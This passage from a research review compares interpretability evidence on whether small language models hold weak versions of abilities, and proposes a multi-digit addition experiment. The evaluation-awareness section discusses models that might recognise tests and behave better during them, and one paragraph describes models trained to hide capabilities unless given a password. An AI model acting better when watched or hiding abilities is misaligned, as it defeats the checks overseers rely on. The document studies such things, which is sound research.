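| The same model after fine-tuning | The existing mechanism explains most of the improvement | Fine-tuning supplies an essential part |
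| A separately trained larger model | Each step has a weaker counterpart in the small model, though not necessarily in the same heads | At least one step has no counterpart |

An early checkpoint can be compared most closely with a later checkpoint of the same model, because researchers can follow individual heads through training. But a head may tend towards a pattern before it has learned anything. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) compared two models with the same size and starting parameters, but training encouraged induction much less in one of them. Some of the same heads showed signs of prefix matching in both models, which suggests that the tendency came partly from the shared starting parameters. A faint pattern in an early checkpoint could therefore be an accident of the model's starting parameters that training later builds on.

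Fine-tuning also starts from the small model's own parameters, so researchers can check whether the same parts perform the task before and after. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) made this comparison for a model's ability to track objects in a passage, which improved after fine-tuning on arithmetic. The same groups of attention heads performed the same roles in both versions, and the gain came mainly from better information about where to find the correct object. The resolution account predicts this, but a model that had failed completely before fine-tuning would be a stronger test.

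Models of different sizes have different heads and activations, so researchers have to compare what their parts do. Tigges, Hanna and Yu (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, found that models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters tended to use similar algorithms and types of components. The heads that carried out an algorithm could change during training while the algorithm stayed the same. A small model could therefore have the same mechanism as a larger one even if the heads that carry it out are in different positions.

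The same seed number gives unrelated starting parameters at different model sizes, so run 3 at 70 million parameters starts no closer to run 3 at 410 million than to run 7 at 410 million. The seed may also set the order of the training text, which the two runs could share, but any similarity this causes comes from the data. If a signal in the small run 3 fails to predict whether the large run 3 learns the task, this is not evidence against either account.

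Item-by-item comparisons between single runs are also noisy. Van der Wal and colleagues compared the answers of Pythia models of the same size but with different seeds. At the end of training, the models' agreement was about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Since even models of the same size agree only moderately, a weak correlation between one small model and one large model is hard to interpret.

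*Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* (2021) deals with this noise by averaging each item's accuracy over many runs. The average shows more reliably which items are easier for models of a given size, but it can hide the fact that some runs learn an ability and others never do. To find out whether a particular small model has a mechanism, researchers still need to measure that model separately.

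## What studies of small-model internals have found

Researchers have looked inside models of many sizes for evaluation awareness, the ability to distinguish test text from text that comes from ordinary use. This ability matters for safety because a model that recognised a test could behave better during it than afterwards. Other studies follow a model's internals through training or compare many training runs of one small model design.

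### Telling a test from ordinary use

Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, examined 15 models with between 270 million and 70 billion parameters. Using 203 short examples that contrasted a test with ordinary use, they subtracted each layer's average activations for ordinary use from its average for tests, and used the resulting direction as a probe. They then measured how well each probe separated 400 other prompts of the two kinds, and scored each model by how far its best layer's AUROC was from chance (0.5).

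The distance grew with model size, and Chaudhary and colleagues describe the trend as a power law that could forecast the awareness of larger models. The resolution account predicts a signal that is weak in small models and strengthens smoothly, but the evidence for this trend is thin. Three of the four model families were tested at only one or two sizes, so much of the trend comes from comparing different families. The researchers also excluded the Qwen models, which didn't follow the trend, because Qwen had reportedly been trained on benchmark questions.

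Taking the best layer also favours large models, since they have more layers and so more chances to score high by luck. With 400 prompts, a layer that contained no relevant information would usually score within 0.06 of 0.5, but the best of several dozen such layers could score further away. Prompt format also mattered, as one 20-billion-parameter model had a substantially higher peak score with its standard chat format than with two alternatives.

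Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, used the same kind of probe on more sizes within each family, including Qwen. Manek also asked each model whether each of the 400 prompts came from a test or ordinary use. The table shows the depth at which the probe worked best, on a scale from 0 at the model's input to 1 at its output.

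| Model | Parameters | Probe AUROC | Depth of best layer | Model's own answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 billion | 0.71 | 0.33 | 56% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5 billion | 0.79 | 0.96 | 49% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 billion | 0.79 | 0.97 | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 0.69 | 0.56 | 59% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 billion | 0.75 | 0.02 | 62% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 billion | 0.73 | 0.03 | 59% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 0.76 | 0.89 | 77% |
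| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 0.66 | 0.98 | 61% |
| Gemma 2 | 27 billion | 0.59 | 0.30 | 51% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 0.87 | 0.38 | 51% |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 0.69 | 0.43 | 52% |

As model size increases, the signal rises, falls and partly recovers in Qwen, and falls steadily in Gemma. A model with only a billion parameters has the highest value. Manek found no sign that the models had memorised the test prompts, which weakens the case for excluding Qwen. Their training data may still have included more general text about AI evaluations.

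The Qwen models with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters seem to encode an answer they can't give. If the probe's scores for the two kinds of prompt follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.79 would allow about 72% correct answers with the best cutoff, yet both models did no better than guessing when asked. The three largest Qwen models were right about 60% of the time, which may mean that small models have the information and larger ones learn to report it. Gemma shows the opposite pattern, since its smallest model answered 77% of the prompts correctly, better than its probe would be expected to do, while its largest was at chance.

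The answer format may explain part of the gap for the smallest Llama model, which gave a usable answer to only 60% of the prompts. Manek measured accuracy on those answers alone.

These probes also probably don't all measure awareness. Qwen's 14-billion-parameter model has 48 layers, so a depth of 0.021 is the first layer. Manek took the activations before each layer's attention step. At that point in the first layer, no token has received information from any other, so the probe's average score can depend only on which tokens a prompt contains. Benchmark questions and ordinary requests often differ in wording, so a probe can separate them even if the model has no concept of being tested. A signal in the first layer is therefore better evidence for a difference in vocabulary than for Manek's suggestion that larger models encode the distinction more abstractly and therefore earlier.

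*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports AUROCs above 0.7 at the best layer in six newer models with about 7 to 49 billion parameters. The smallest Qwen model in Manek's study also scored above 0.7. The two results may rest on different prompts, so they don't prove that the signal stays constant with size, but they give no reason to think it first appears in large models.

### Task requirements a model doesn't state

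Comparing a probe with a classifier that sees only the text would show how much of the probe's success comes from wording. Neither Chaudhary and colleagues nor Manek made this comparison, but Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) did in *Structured but Silent*, for a different kind of information. They asked whether a model's activations show what a user's request requires before the model starts to answer. These requirements can include outside information, processing such as arithmetic, and an action that changes something in the world, such as booking a flight.

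These three yes-or-no properties give eight kinds of request. Choo and colleagues trained linear probes on 1,600 requests and tested them on 920 others. A prediction counted as correct only if it got all three properties right, so guessing would score 12.5%. They also gave each model the definitions and four worked examples, and asked it to label the same requests in words.

| Model | Probe on activations | Best text-only classifier | Model's own labels |
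|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 94.0% | 86.0% | 68.0% |
| Qwen 3, 8 billion | 92.5% | 86.0% | 59.7% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 94.8% | 86.0% | 69.5% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 92.5% | 86.0% | 54.4% |

The text-only classifier scored 86%, so a probe could get most of these requests right without using anything the model had computed. But the activations seem to contain additional information. On 220 requests with misleading wording, such as a report titled "Current Stock" that already supplies the number the user wants, the probes scored 58% to 62%, while the best text-only classifier scored 39%.

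The gap between the probes and the models' own labels is harder to interpret, because the probes learned from 1,600 labelled requests while each model saw four examples. Some labels also follow conventions that a model might not apply consistently. For instance, "find a hotel" counts as leaving the world unchanged even if the user probably means to book one. Llama's labels for whether a request changes the world were still 98% correct, almost as accurate as its probe's. The gap came mainly from labels for whether a request needed outside information, where Llama was right 79% of the time and its probe 97%.

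Choo and colleagues gave the models no tools, so their experiment doesn't show whether a model would search for a fact when its activations indicate that it needs one. The study adds to the evidence that models can encode more than they report, but because its models are nearly the same size, it doesn't show that small models do this more than large ones.

### When circuits form

Circuit studies look for the parts of a model that use the information it encodes. A circuit is a small set of connected components that accounts for most of a model's performance on a task. Tigges and colleagues looked for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters throughout training. They searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of a model's performance when they replaced activations outside it with those from a prompt that called for a different answer.

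The four simple tasks required a model to work out which of two people received an object, choose "he" or "she" to match a name, complete a year so that a war ended after it began, and make a verb agree with its subject. Tigges and colleagues measured the performance of the two largest Pythia models (6.9 billion and 12 billion parameters) but didn't search them for circuits, to save computation.

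Above a low minimum size, models learned each task after training on about the same amount of text. All the models learned the pronoun task at roughly the same rate, and those with at least 160 million parameters learned the year task at roughly the same rate. On the two-person task, the models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest, while the two largest learned about as slowly as the 160-million-parameter model. Only the 70-million-parameter model never learned that task.

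The relevant attention heads also formed at similar times in models of different sizes. In most models, induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens of training, and performance on the year task rose immediately afterwards. The two-person task depends on name-mover heads, which attend to the correct name and copy it. These heads formed after 2 billion to 8 billion tokens, during or just before the rise in performance. Like the results of Olsson and colleagues, this favours the view that capabilities are born during training over the view that they are born when models reach a large size.

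In the 160-million-parameter model, one head became a name-mover after 4 billion tokens and stopped acting as one at 30 billion, while performance on the task stayed steady. That model's circuit for the two-person task also lacked duplicate-token heads, which detect that a name has appeared before, although the larger models' circuits had them. Researchers who looked for an exact copy of a large model's mechanism could wrongly conclude that this smaller model had no mechanism for the task.

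This method's most important limit is that it requires a model that can already do the task. Tigges and colleagues note that circuits from early checkpoints with poor performance are generally not meaningful, and they left the 70-million-parameter model out of their detailed analysis of the two-person task because it never learned it. That model might have had most of the circuit or none of it, and the two accounts disagree about which.

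Its failure also does not prove that 70 million parameters are too few, because small models depend more than larger ones on well-chosen training settings, such as how far each step changes the parameters. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) found that 8% of randomly chosen settings brought a 4-million-parameter model close to its best loss, compared with 28% for a 134-million-parameter model.

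### Changes in activations before an ability appears

Since a circuit search needs a working mechanism, some researchers use measurements that they can make on any checkpoint. Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, used one called RankMe, which estimates how many directions a model's activations vary in. The calculation breaks the activations for a set of prompts down into separate directions and finds each one's share $s_i$ of the total size. Then

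$$\text{RankMe} = \exp\left(-\sum_i s_i \ln s_i\right)$$

If ten directions have equal shares, RankMe is 10. If one direction accounts for everything, it is 1.

Billa trained six transformers, with 405,000 to 151 million parameters, on eight tasks at once. The tasks ranged from copying digits to multiplication, each at three levels of difficulty. Billa dated an ability to the first of three consecutive checkpoints with at least 50% accuracy. By this standard, the models learned 142 of the 144 combinations of task, level and size. The two exceptions were the smallest model and the largest model, whose training stopped early, both on the hardest multiplication problems.

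On the harder tasks, the larger models tended to reach 50% sooner. At the middle level of difficulty, the smallest model took 5,700 steps to learn addition and 6,900 to learn multiplication, while the largest took 2,600 and 3,400. Since even the smallest model learned nearly everything, the experiment provides little evidence for a general size threshold.

RankMe always fell sharply during the first 1,000 steps and then recovered, and accuracy on the harder tasks rose only later. The fall came before every hard task that a model learned, at every size. Among the hard tasks, the lowest value of RankMe predicted the order of learning no better than chance. Billa concludes that RankMe can be used to tell whether a model will learn an ability, but not when it will learn it relative to others.

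RankMe is not enough to tell whether a model will learn an ability. If activations change in the first 1,000 steps on every task, the change will precede anything the model learns later. The change also occurred on multiplication in the smallest model, which never learned the hardest problems.

Billa's results for Pythia give a clearer example. On a logical deduction task, the 2.8-billion-parameter model scored 0% up to step 10,000, then reached 24% at step 50,000 and 50% at the end of training. RankMe had fallen to 7.8 by step 32 and recovered by step 1,000, long before accuracy began to rise. In the 410-million-parameter model, RankMe fell to 6.8 at the same step and recovered in the same way, but accuracy peaked at 28% and then dropped to 4%. The early change in RankMe was nearly the same in both models, though only the larger one learned the task.

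Billa also found that RankMe ranked seven sets of prompts in almost the same order in small and large Pythia models. The order was identical at 160 million and 410 million parameters, and its correlation with the order at 2.8 billion was 0.964, which corresponds to two neighbouring sets changing places. This suggests that small models are a good guide to how a larger model's activations will change, although using the same prompts for every model could produce a similar order regardless of the models' abilities, because some sets were much more varied than others.

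### Probes that find answers before a model gives them

Billa also trained probes to predict each character of the answer from the activations. At the last checkpoint before an ability appeared, the probes scored far higher than the models. This gap is weaker evidence for the resolution account than it appears, because the probes were scored on each character, while the models were scored on whether the whole answer was right.

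| Task, smallest model | Whole answers the model got right | Characters the probe got right |
|---|---|---|
| Copy five digits | 0% | 81% |
| Say whether the number of 1s is odd or even | 49% | 87% |
| Add two-digit numbers | 43% | 75% |
| Multiply one-digit by two-digit numbers | 44% | 76% |

For arithmetic, the difference in scoring could account for most of the gap. A model that gets each character right 75% of the time, independently, will get 56% of two-character answers and 42% of three-character answers right. The smallest model's 43% on addition is in that range, so its activations may have contained little information beyond what was already evident in its answers.

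Spelling creates a similar problem on the odd-or-even task. The models wrote ODD or EVEN one letter at a time, and the first letter determines the rest. A probe that guessed the first letter at random and spelled the rest correctly would get about 86% of the letters right, close to the reported 87%. Billa also acknowledges that probes did well at comparing numbers even when the network had random weights.

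Copying is better evidence. If the probe's errors were independent across digits, its 81% accuracy per digit would give five correct digits about 35% of the time, yet the model got no complete answers right. The activations seem to have contained information about the digits that the model didn't use in its output, though the probe may have computed part of the answer itself.

Billa also found that the models' log probability for the correct answer passed the midpoint of its rise 3 to 15 times earlier in training than accuracy passed 50%. At that midpoint, accuracy was usually between 0% and 15%. The resolution account predicts this kind of gradual improvement, but Billa observed it within single training runs, not across model sizes.

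### Attention patterns that predict which rule a model learned

A better test of an internal signal is whether it distinguishes models that will succeed from models that won't. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, using 270 transformers that learned to accept or reject strings of parentheses. The models had one to three layers and 53,000 to 153,000 parameters.

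A model could fit the training strings by accepting any string with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, or by checking that the parentheses were properly nested. Each model judged at least 99% of familiar strings correctly. To find out which rule each had learned, the researchers used strings such as "))((", which has equal numbers but isn't properly nested.

Li and colleagues tried to predict which rule each model followed from its attention on familiar strings alone. They looked for attention heads that distinguished positions where the string so far had more closing than opening parentheses from all other positions. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected most of the new strings, as the nesting rule requires. But only 68% of the models that did so had such a head, so its absence was weaker evidence.

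The one-layer models had none of these heads, and none of them learned to check nesting. Among the deeper models, adding layers did not consistently help, and two-layer models tended towards the nesting rule more than three-layer models did.

Training settings are a confound because they could affect both the attention patterns and the rule. Li and colleagues therefore tested their predictions on held-out models, including some with combinations of depth and weight decay that were absent from the predictor's training data. The table gives the AUROC for predicting which models follow the nesting rule.

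| Information used for the prediction | New models, familiar settings | New models, unfamiliar settings |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of a relevant head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General statistics of attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When the predictor had seen similar models, the training settings alone gave the best predictions. When the settings were unfamiliar, they were almost useless as predictors, while attention still predicted moderately well. This is good evidence that the internal signal carries information beyond what the training settings provide.

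Li and colleagues found a weaker effect in 79 models that turned statements into questions, the task on which some of Zhao and colleagues' runs had learned the wrong rule. The models had about 19 million parameters each and differed essentially only in their random seeds. The signal was a head that attended to the main auxiliary verb. The reported figures imply that about 45 of the 59 models with this head mostly followed the correct rule, compared with 8 of the 20 without it.

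A signal that predicts whether a model follows a rule may still play no part in applying it. Li and colleagues tested this by making every attention head in the parentheses models spread its attention evenly. This made models worse at checking nesting if their heads had attended to the violations in the new strings, but better if their heads had attended to all the other places. Heads of the second kind were more common in models that checked nesting, even though they interfered with the rule. In the question models, disabling the predictive heads changed accuracy on the new sentences by less than one percentage point.

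This complicates the search for weak mechanisms in small models. A faint attention pattern might predict that a model will succeed without being an early version of the mechanism responsible. A researcher who tested only familiar strings could also wrongly conclude that the heads did nothing. Spreading attention evenly reduced accuracy on those strings by only 0.6% on average, even in models where it had large effects on new strings.

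Each of these predictions concerns the same model whose attention the researchers examined. The studies by Li and colleagues, Tigges and colleagues, Manek, and Billa did not test whether an internal signal in a small model predicts which individual items a larger model gets right. Manek came closest by giving all 11 models the same 400 prompts, but compared only their overall scores.

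## Experiments that could separate the accounts

Researchers could test the two accounts more directly by applying several existing methods to the same capability in the same models. Multi-digit addition is a good choice because each problem has one right answer and new problems are plentiful. The proposed test below has six steps.

### The capability and the models

Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, found that when a two-layer transformer does addition, its first layer mostly adds the digits in each column. In the second layer, attention determines which columns should receive a carried 1, and the neurons after it add the 1. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) covers 46 small models trained on addition, subtraction or both. Every accurate model contained the same basic circuit, although the attention heads responsible for each subtask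 varied. Researchers can therefore look for a carrying mechanism by what the heads do rather than where they are.

The proposed test would use transformers with one to twelve layers, all trained from scratch on the same eight-digit sums. The hardest sums have long chains of carries. For example, 38,205,917 + 61,794,082 is 99,999,999, but adding 1 to the second number makes the answer 100,000,000. In such sums, the first digit of the answer depends on the last digits of the numbers being added.

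### Step 1: measure rare successes and check the method

Sampling until a model succeeds, as in PassUntil, can estimate a tiny success rate, but finding out what produces the successes is harder. A model that never carried would still get about 1.5% of eight-digit sums right ($0.55^7$), because the two digits in a random column add up to 9 or less 55% of the time. Researchers should therefore measure success separately on sums that need carries, especially those with long chains of carries.

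Researchers can also change one digit and measure how the model's probabilities change. When the second number in the example goes up by 1, a model with even a weak carrying mechanism should give more probability to 1 as the first digit of the answer and less to 9.

Another experiment could test whether the method works on new combinations of digits. If the training sums never include 7 + 8 in the thousands column, and the model still solves sums that do, it has a rule that goes beyond its examples. Failure would be less informative, because a model could carry correctly but still fail on a pair it had never seen in that position. This could happen in a model like the one described in *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023), which handled each digit position in a separate stream.

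### Step 2: train many models of each size

A low average success rate at one size may mean many weak models or a few strong ones. Testing the models from 200 runs on 1,000 sums each would show which, because a model with even a 1% success rate would almost certainly get at least one right.

Real results may be less tidy, so researchers need a statistical test for clusters. Zhao and colleagues used Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a set of results departs from the closest distribution with a single peak. They also found that clusters among poorly performing models sometimes appeared in loss but not in accuracy. In their language-model experiments, the loss on exam questions formed clusters, but the distribution of ordinary training loss had a single smooth peak, so general variation in training did not explain the split.

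This step is feasible for small models. Zhao and colleagues' addition runs each took at most six hours on one graphics processor, so 200 runs at each of eight depths would take no more than 9,600 processor-hours. The later steps could also use models from these runs, including runs with rare successes, failed runs of the same size, and runs from a size at which every run failed.

### Step 3: disable the suspected mechanism

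Researchers would next identify the heads in the small model that seem most likely to handle carrying, and ablate them. If the model's rare successes depend on those heads, it should stop solving sums that need carries but still solve those that don't. Ablating the same number of randomly chosen heads should have much less effect.

A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts should succeed about ten times in 10,000. If it never succeeds after the ablation, chance is a very unlikely explanation. Measuring the log probability of the right answer would take fewer samples and also detect a partial loss.

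Even a selective effect doesn't establish what a head does. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) ablated heads in three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. One head in a Qwen model seemed especially important for arithmetic, but further tests showed that the damage from ablating it wasn't specific to arithmetic. Comparing sums with and without carries helps narrow down a head's role, because a head that merely supports writing an answer should matter for both.

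### Step 4: compare fine-tuning with a matched control

Snell and colleagues showed that fine-tuning lets weaker models succeed, but not whether it reveals an existing ability or creates a new one. A useful control would be a second model with the same design, a similar loss and the same accuracy on carry-free sums, but without the suspected precursor of carrying.

One control is a model trained from the same starting parameters on carry-free sums only. However, that model may have learned never to carry, which fine-tuning would have to undo. Another control is a copy of the small model with its suspected carrying heads reset to their starting values. Researchers would then reset an equal number of unrelated heads in the model they are testing, so that both have damage to repair. Using both controls would be best because they have different flaws.

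Researchers would fine-tune the model and its controls on the same sums, in the same order, and count how many examples each needs to reach 90% on new sums with carries. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, offer a more detailed measure of how much a model learns:

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i - nL_{\text{test}}$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$ just before the model trains on it, and $L_{\text{test}}$ is the finished model's average loss on new examples. If four examples have losses of 3, 2, 1 and 1 nats, and the final test loss is 0.5 nats, the excess description length (EDL) is 7 − 4 × 0.5 = 5 nats, or about 7.2 bits.

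When fine-tuning brings out an existing ability, Donoway and colleagues expect EDL per example to fall steadily as the training set grows. When it teaches a new one, EDL per example may rise at first, because the model can't generalise until it has seen several components of the task. They report that teaching a model a relevant skill first reduced the information it needed by a factor of 10 to 100. Shuffled labels gave an EDL near zero, so they are a useful check. *Bits That Count* reports similar differences on arithmetic and other tasks, where a single example was sometimes enough to bring out an ability.

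A calculation helps show what counts as few examples. There are 100 ordered pairs of digits, and seeing them all would take about 519 random draws on average, or about 65 eight-digit sums. A model that had to see every pair before it could add would therefore need at least about 65 sums, or several hundred if it learned each column separately. Success after ten sums would suggest that the model already knew most digit sums, though not necessarily how to carry.

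The answer format can distort the comparison. Donoway and colleagues point out that models learn a format quickly, so early progress may have little to do with the task. Researchers should first train all the models on the format using carry-free sums, and should score only the digits of the answer.

Including a model that definitely has the ability would also help. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) trained models to hide capabilities unless the prompt contained a password. If any small model learned to add, researchers could train a copy to hide addition in the same way, then measure how many examples it takes to restore addition without the password.

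Another test is to limit how many parameters fine-tuning can change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could recover up to half of a performance gap. If changing so few parameters enabled a small model to carry, the model probably already had most of the mechanism.

Fast learning still fits both accounts, because a model might lack one essential part and learn it quickly. Slow learning also fits both. In *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, 29 worked solutions substantially improved the reasoning of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, but models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters gained little or got worse. The smaller models may have lacked the ability, or they may have needed more examples to use it.

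### Step 5: find out what a patch supplies

A patch releases a capability if it lets the small model's own parts compute the answer, and imports the capability if it supplies the answer or a missing part of the mechanism. Either can correct a wrong answer, so a rise in accuracy alone doesn't distinguish them.

The donor could be the fine-tuned copy from the previous step, because its activations have the same layout as the original model's. Activations from a larger model would need translating, and a flexible enough translation could do the addition itself.

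The important control is to take the donor's activations from a different sum. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) uses this kind of control to separate information about one question from information that helps with others. Suppose the small model has to add 4,817 and 2,356, and the donor's activations come from 6,248 + 1,975. The small model's answer after the patch would show whether the patch supplied information about the donor's sum or information that helps with other sums too.

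| Answer after the patch | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| 7,173 | The model added its own numbers correctly |
| 8,223 | The patch supplied the donor's answer |
| 7,273 | The patch supplied the donor's carries, and the model added its own digits |

Only 7,173 is evidence of release. To rule out luck, researchers would repeat the test on many pairs of sums with different carries. They would also try patches from random heads and patches averaged over many sums to remove information about any single sum.

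The patches Baherwani and colleagues used on Pythia would fail this test because they came from a run on the same prompt. In the addition test, researchers would also choose heads on one set of sums and measure the effect on another.

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* reports a good example of release. The models had to complete three-token patterns by a rule, such as making the third token match the first. With no examples in the prompt, Google's Gemma 2, with about 2 billion parameters, followed this rule 1% of the time. Adding a fixed vector, averaged over other prompts, raised the success rate to 86%. The vector couldn't contain the answer to each new prompt, so the model must have retrieved the token itself. When the researcher disabled the heads that retrieve the token, success fell to 13%. But the original prompt hadn't indicated which rule to follow, so the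 model first failed because it lacked information, not because its ability was weak.

Quirke's results show why controls matter. Moving a head's activation from a prompt about adding times into one about subtracting them raised the log probability of the addition answer by 1.21. But a control patch that didn't change the operation raised it by 1.34, so the first patch had affected the answer without transferring addition.

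Patching can also mislead in other ways:

- It may activate a route that the model doesn't normally use. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) discusses a case in which patching one direction within a layer changed a measure of the model's preference by 46.7%, while patching the whole layer changed it by only 8%. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) notes that researchers disagree about how common this is.
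- It may put the model into a state that it would never reach on its own. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found this problem across a wide range of methods.

If patching activations fails, researchers can replace a head's parameters instead. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Weight Patching*, using pairs of models that had the same design but differed in how well they followed instructions. They point out that a head can look important in activation patching just because it collects what earlier parts computed. For addition, the replacement parameters would contain no information about a particular sum, so they could supply a missing procedure but not the answer. If replacing the parameters of a head that handles carrying worked, but patching in activations from other sums didn't, this would suggest that the small model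 lacked part of the mechanism.

### Step 6: predict individual answers before training a larger model

The last step would test whether signals in the small model predict which sums a larger model solves. Before training the larger model, researchers would publish a prediction for each of several thousand sums, the signal they used, and their scoring method. Publishing these first would keep them from choosing a signal afterward that matched the results by chance. In a 12-layer model with eight heads per layer, about five of the 96 heads would pass a test with a 5% false-positive rate even if none had any predictive value.

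The predictions should do better than those based only on the number of carries and the length of the longest chain, and better than those from the matched control in Step 4. If a model without the precursor predicts the results just as well, the signal probably reflects which sums are hard. Researchers should report results with and without adjusting for difficulty, since the adjustment can remove real evidence of a shared method.

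The larger model needs to fail on a fair number of sums. Researchers could train it with many seeds, check that the runs don't split into those that can add and those that can't, and then average its success on each sum.

### What the outcomes would favour

| Step | Outcome | Account favoured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The small model sometimes solves long chains of carries, including new combinations of digits | Resolution |
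| 1 | It solves only sums without carries | Resolution for adding columns, birth for carrying |
| 2 | Nearly every run succeeds at a similar low rate | Resolution, if Step 1 finds the right method |
| 2 | A few runs succeed almost always and the rest never do | Birth within individual runs, without a fixed size threshold |
| 2 | No run succeeds below a certain size, even with more training | Birth, though very rare successes remain possible |
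| 3 | Ablating the carrying heads removes only successes that need carries | Resolution |
| 3 | Ablation has no clear effect | Either, since the model may have backup parts |
| 4 | The small model needs far fewer examples than its controls | Either, since it may have the whole mechanism or only precursors |
| 4 | It needs as many examples as its controls | Birth, if the hidden-ability model learns quickly |
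| 5 | A patch from a different sum makes the model add its own numbers | Resolution |
| 5 | Only new parameters make it carry | Birth of the missing part |
| 5 | The patch produces the donor's answer | Neither, since it imported the answer |
| 6 | The signal predicts results beyond difficulty and the control | Either, since precursors could also predict success |
| 6 | The signal predicts nothing more | Either, since failures may be random or the mechanism new |

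Settling the dispute would take several results that agree. There would be strong evidence for resolution if a small model sometimes solved long carry chains, stopped doing so when researchers disabled its carrying heads, and carried reliably after a patch from a different sum. The evidence would strongly favor birth if every small-model run failed on carries, learned them no faster than its controls, and needed new parameters before any patch worked.

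### Cost, failed searches and other ways to add

The largest language models cost too much to train more than a few times, and even five failures in five runs would be compatible with a success rate of up to about 45% per run. Resetting only the last layers of a trained model, as Zhao and colleagues did, is cheaper but can't show how often the mechanism would form in a model trained from scratch.

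A failed search for a mechanism also doesn't prove that the model lacks one. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports vectors that changed a model's behaviour even though a standard method for reading intermediate activations could not decode them. In one of Quirke's tests, adding a direction associated with a different operation never produced that operation's answer in 32 attempts. The true rate could still have been as high as 10.9%, and the relevant information could have been elsewhere in the model. Quirke accepted such a failure as evidence only if the test passed checks set in advance, including a check that the intervention had a measurable effect. The addition test should meet the same requirement.

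Results from small models may not apply to language models, which might add in a different way. Kruthoff found suggestive evidence of the carrying method in three language models with 7 billion parameters. But *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) cites research in which language models relied on rules of thumb tied to ranges of input numbers, with no separate circuit for carrying. If a larger model adds that way, researchers searching for carrying heads in a smaller one would be looking for the wrong mechanism. They would first have to identify the larger model's method, then repeat the ablation, fine-tuning and patching tests on the parts that implement it.
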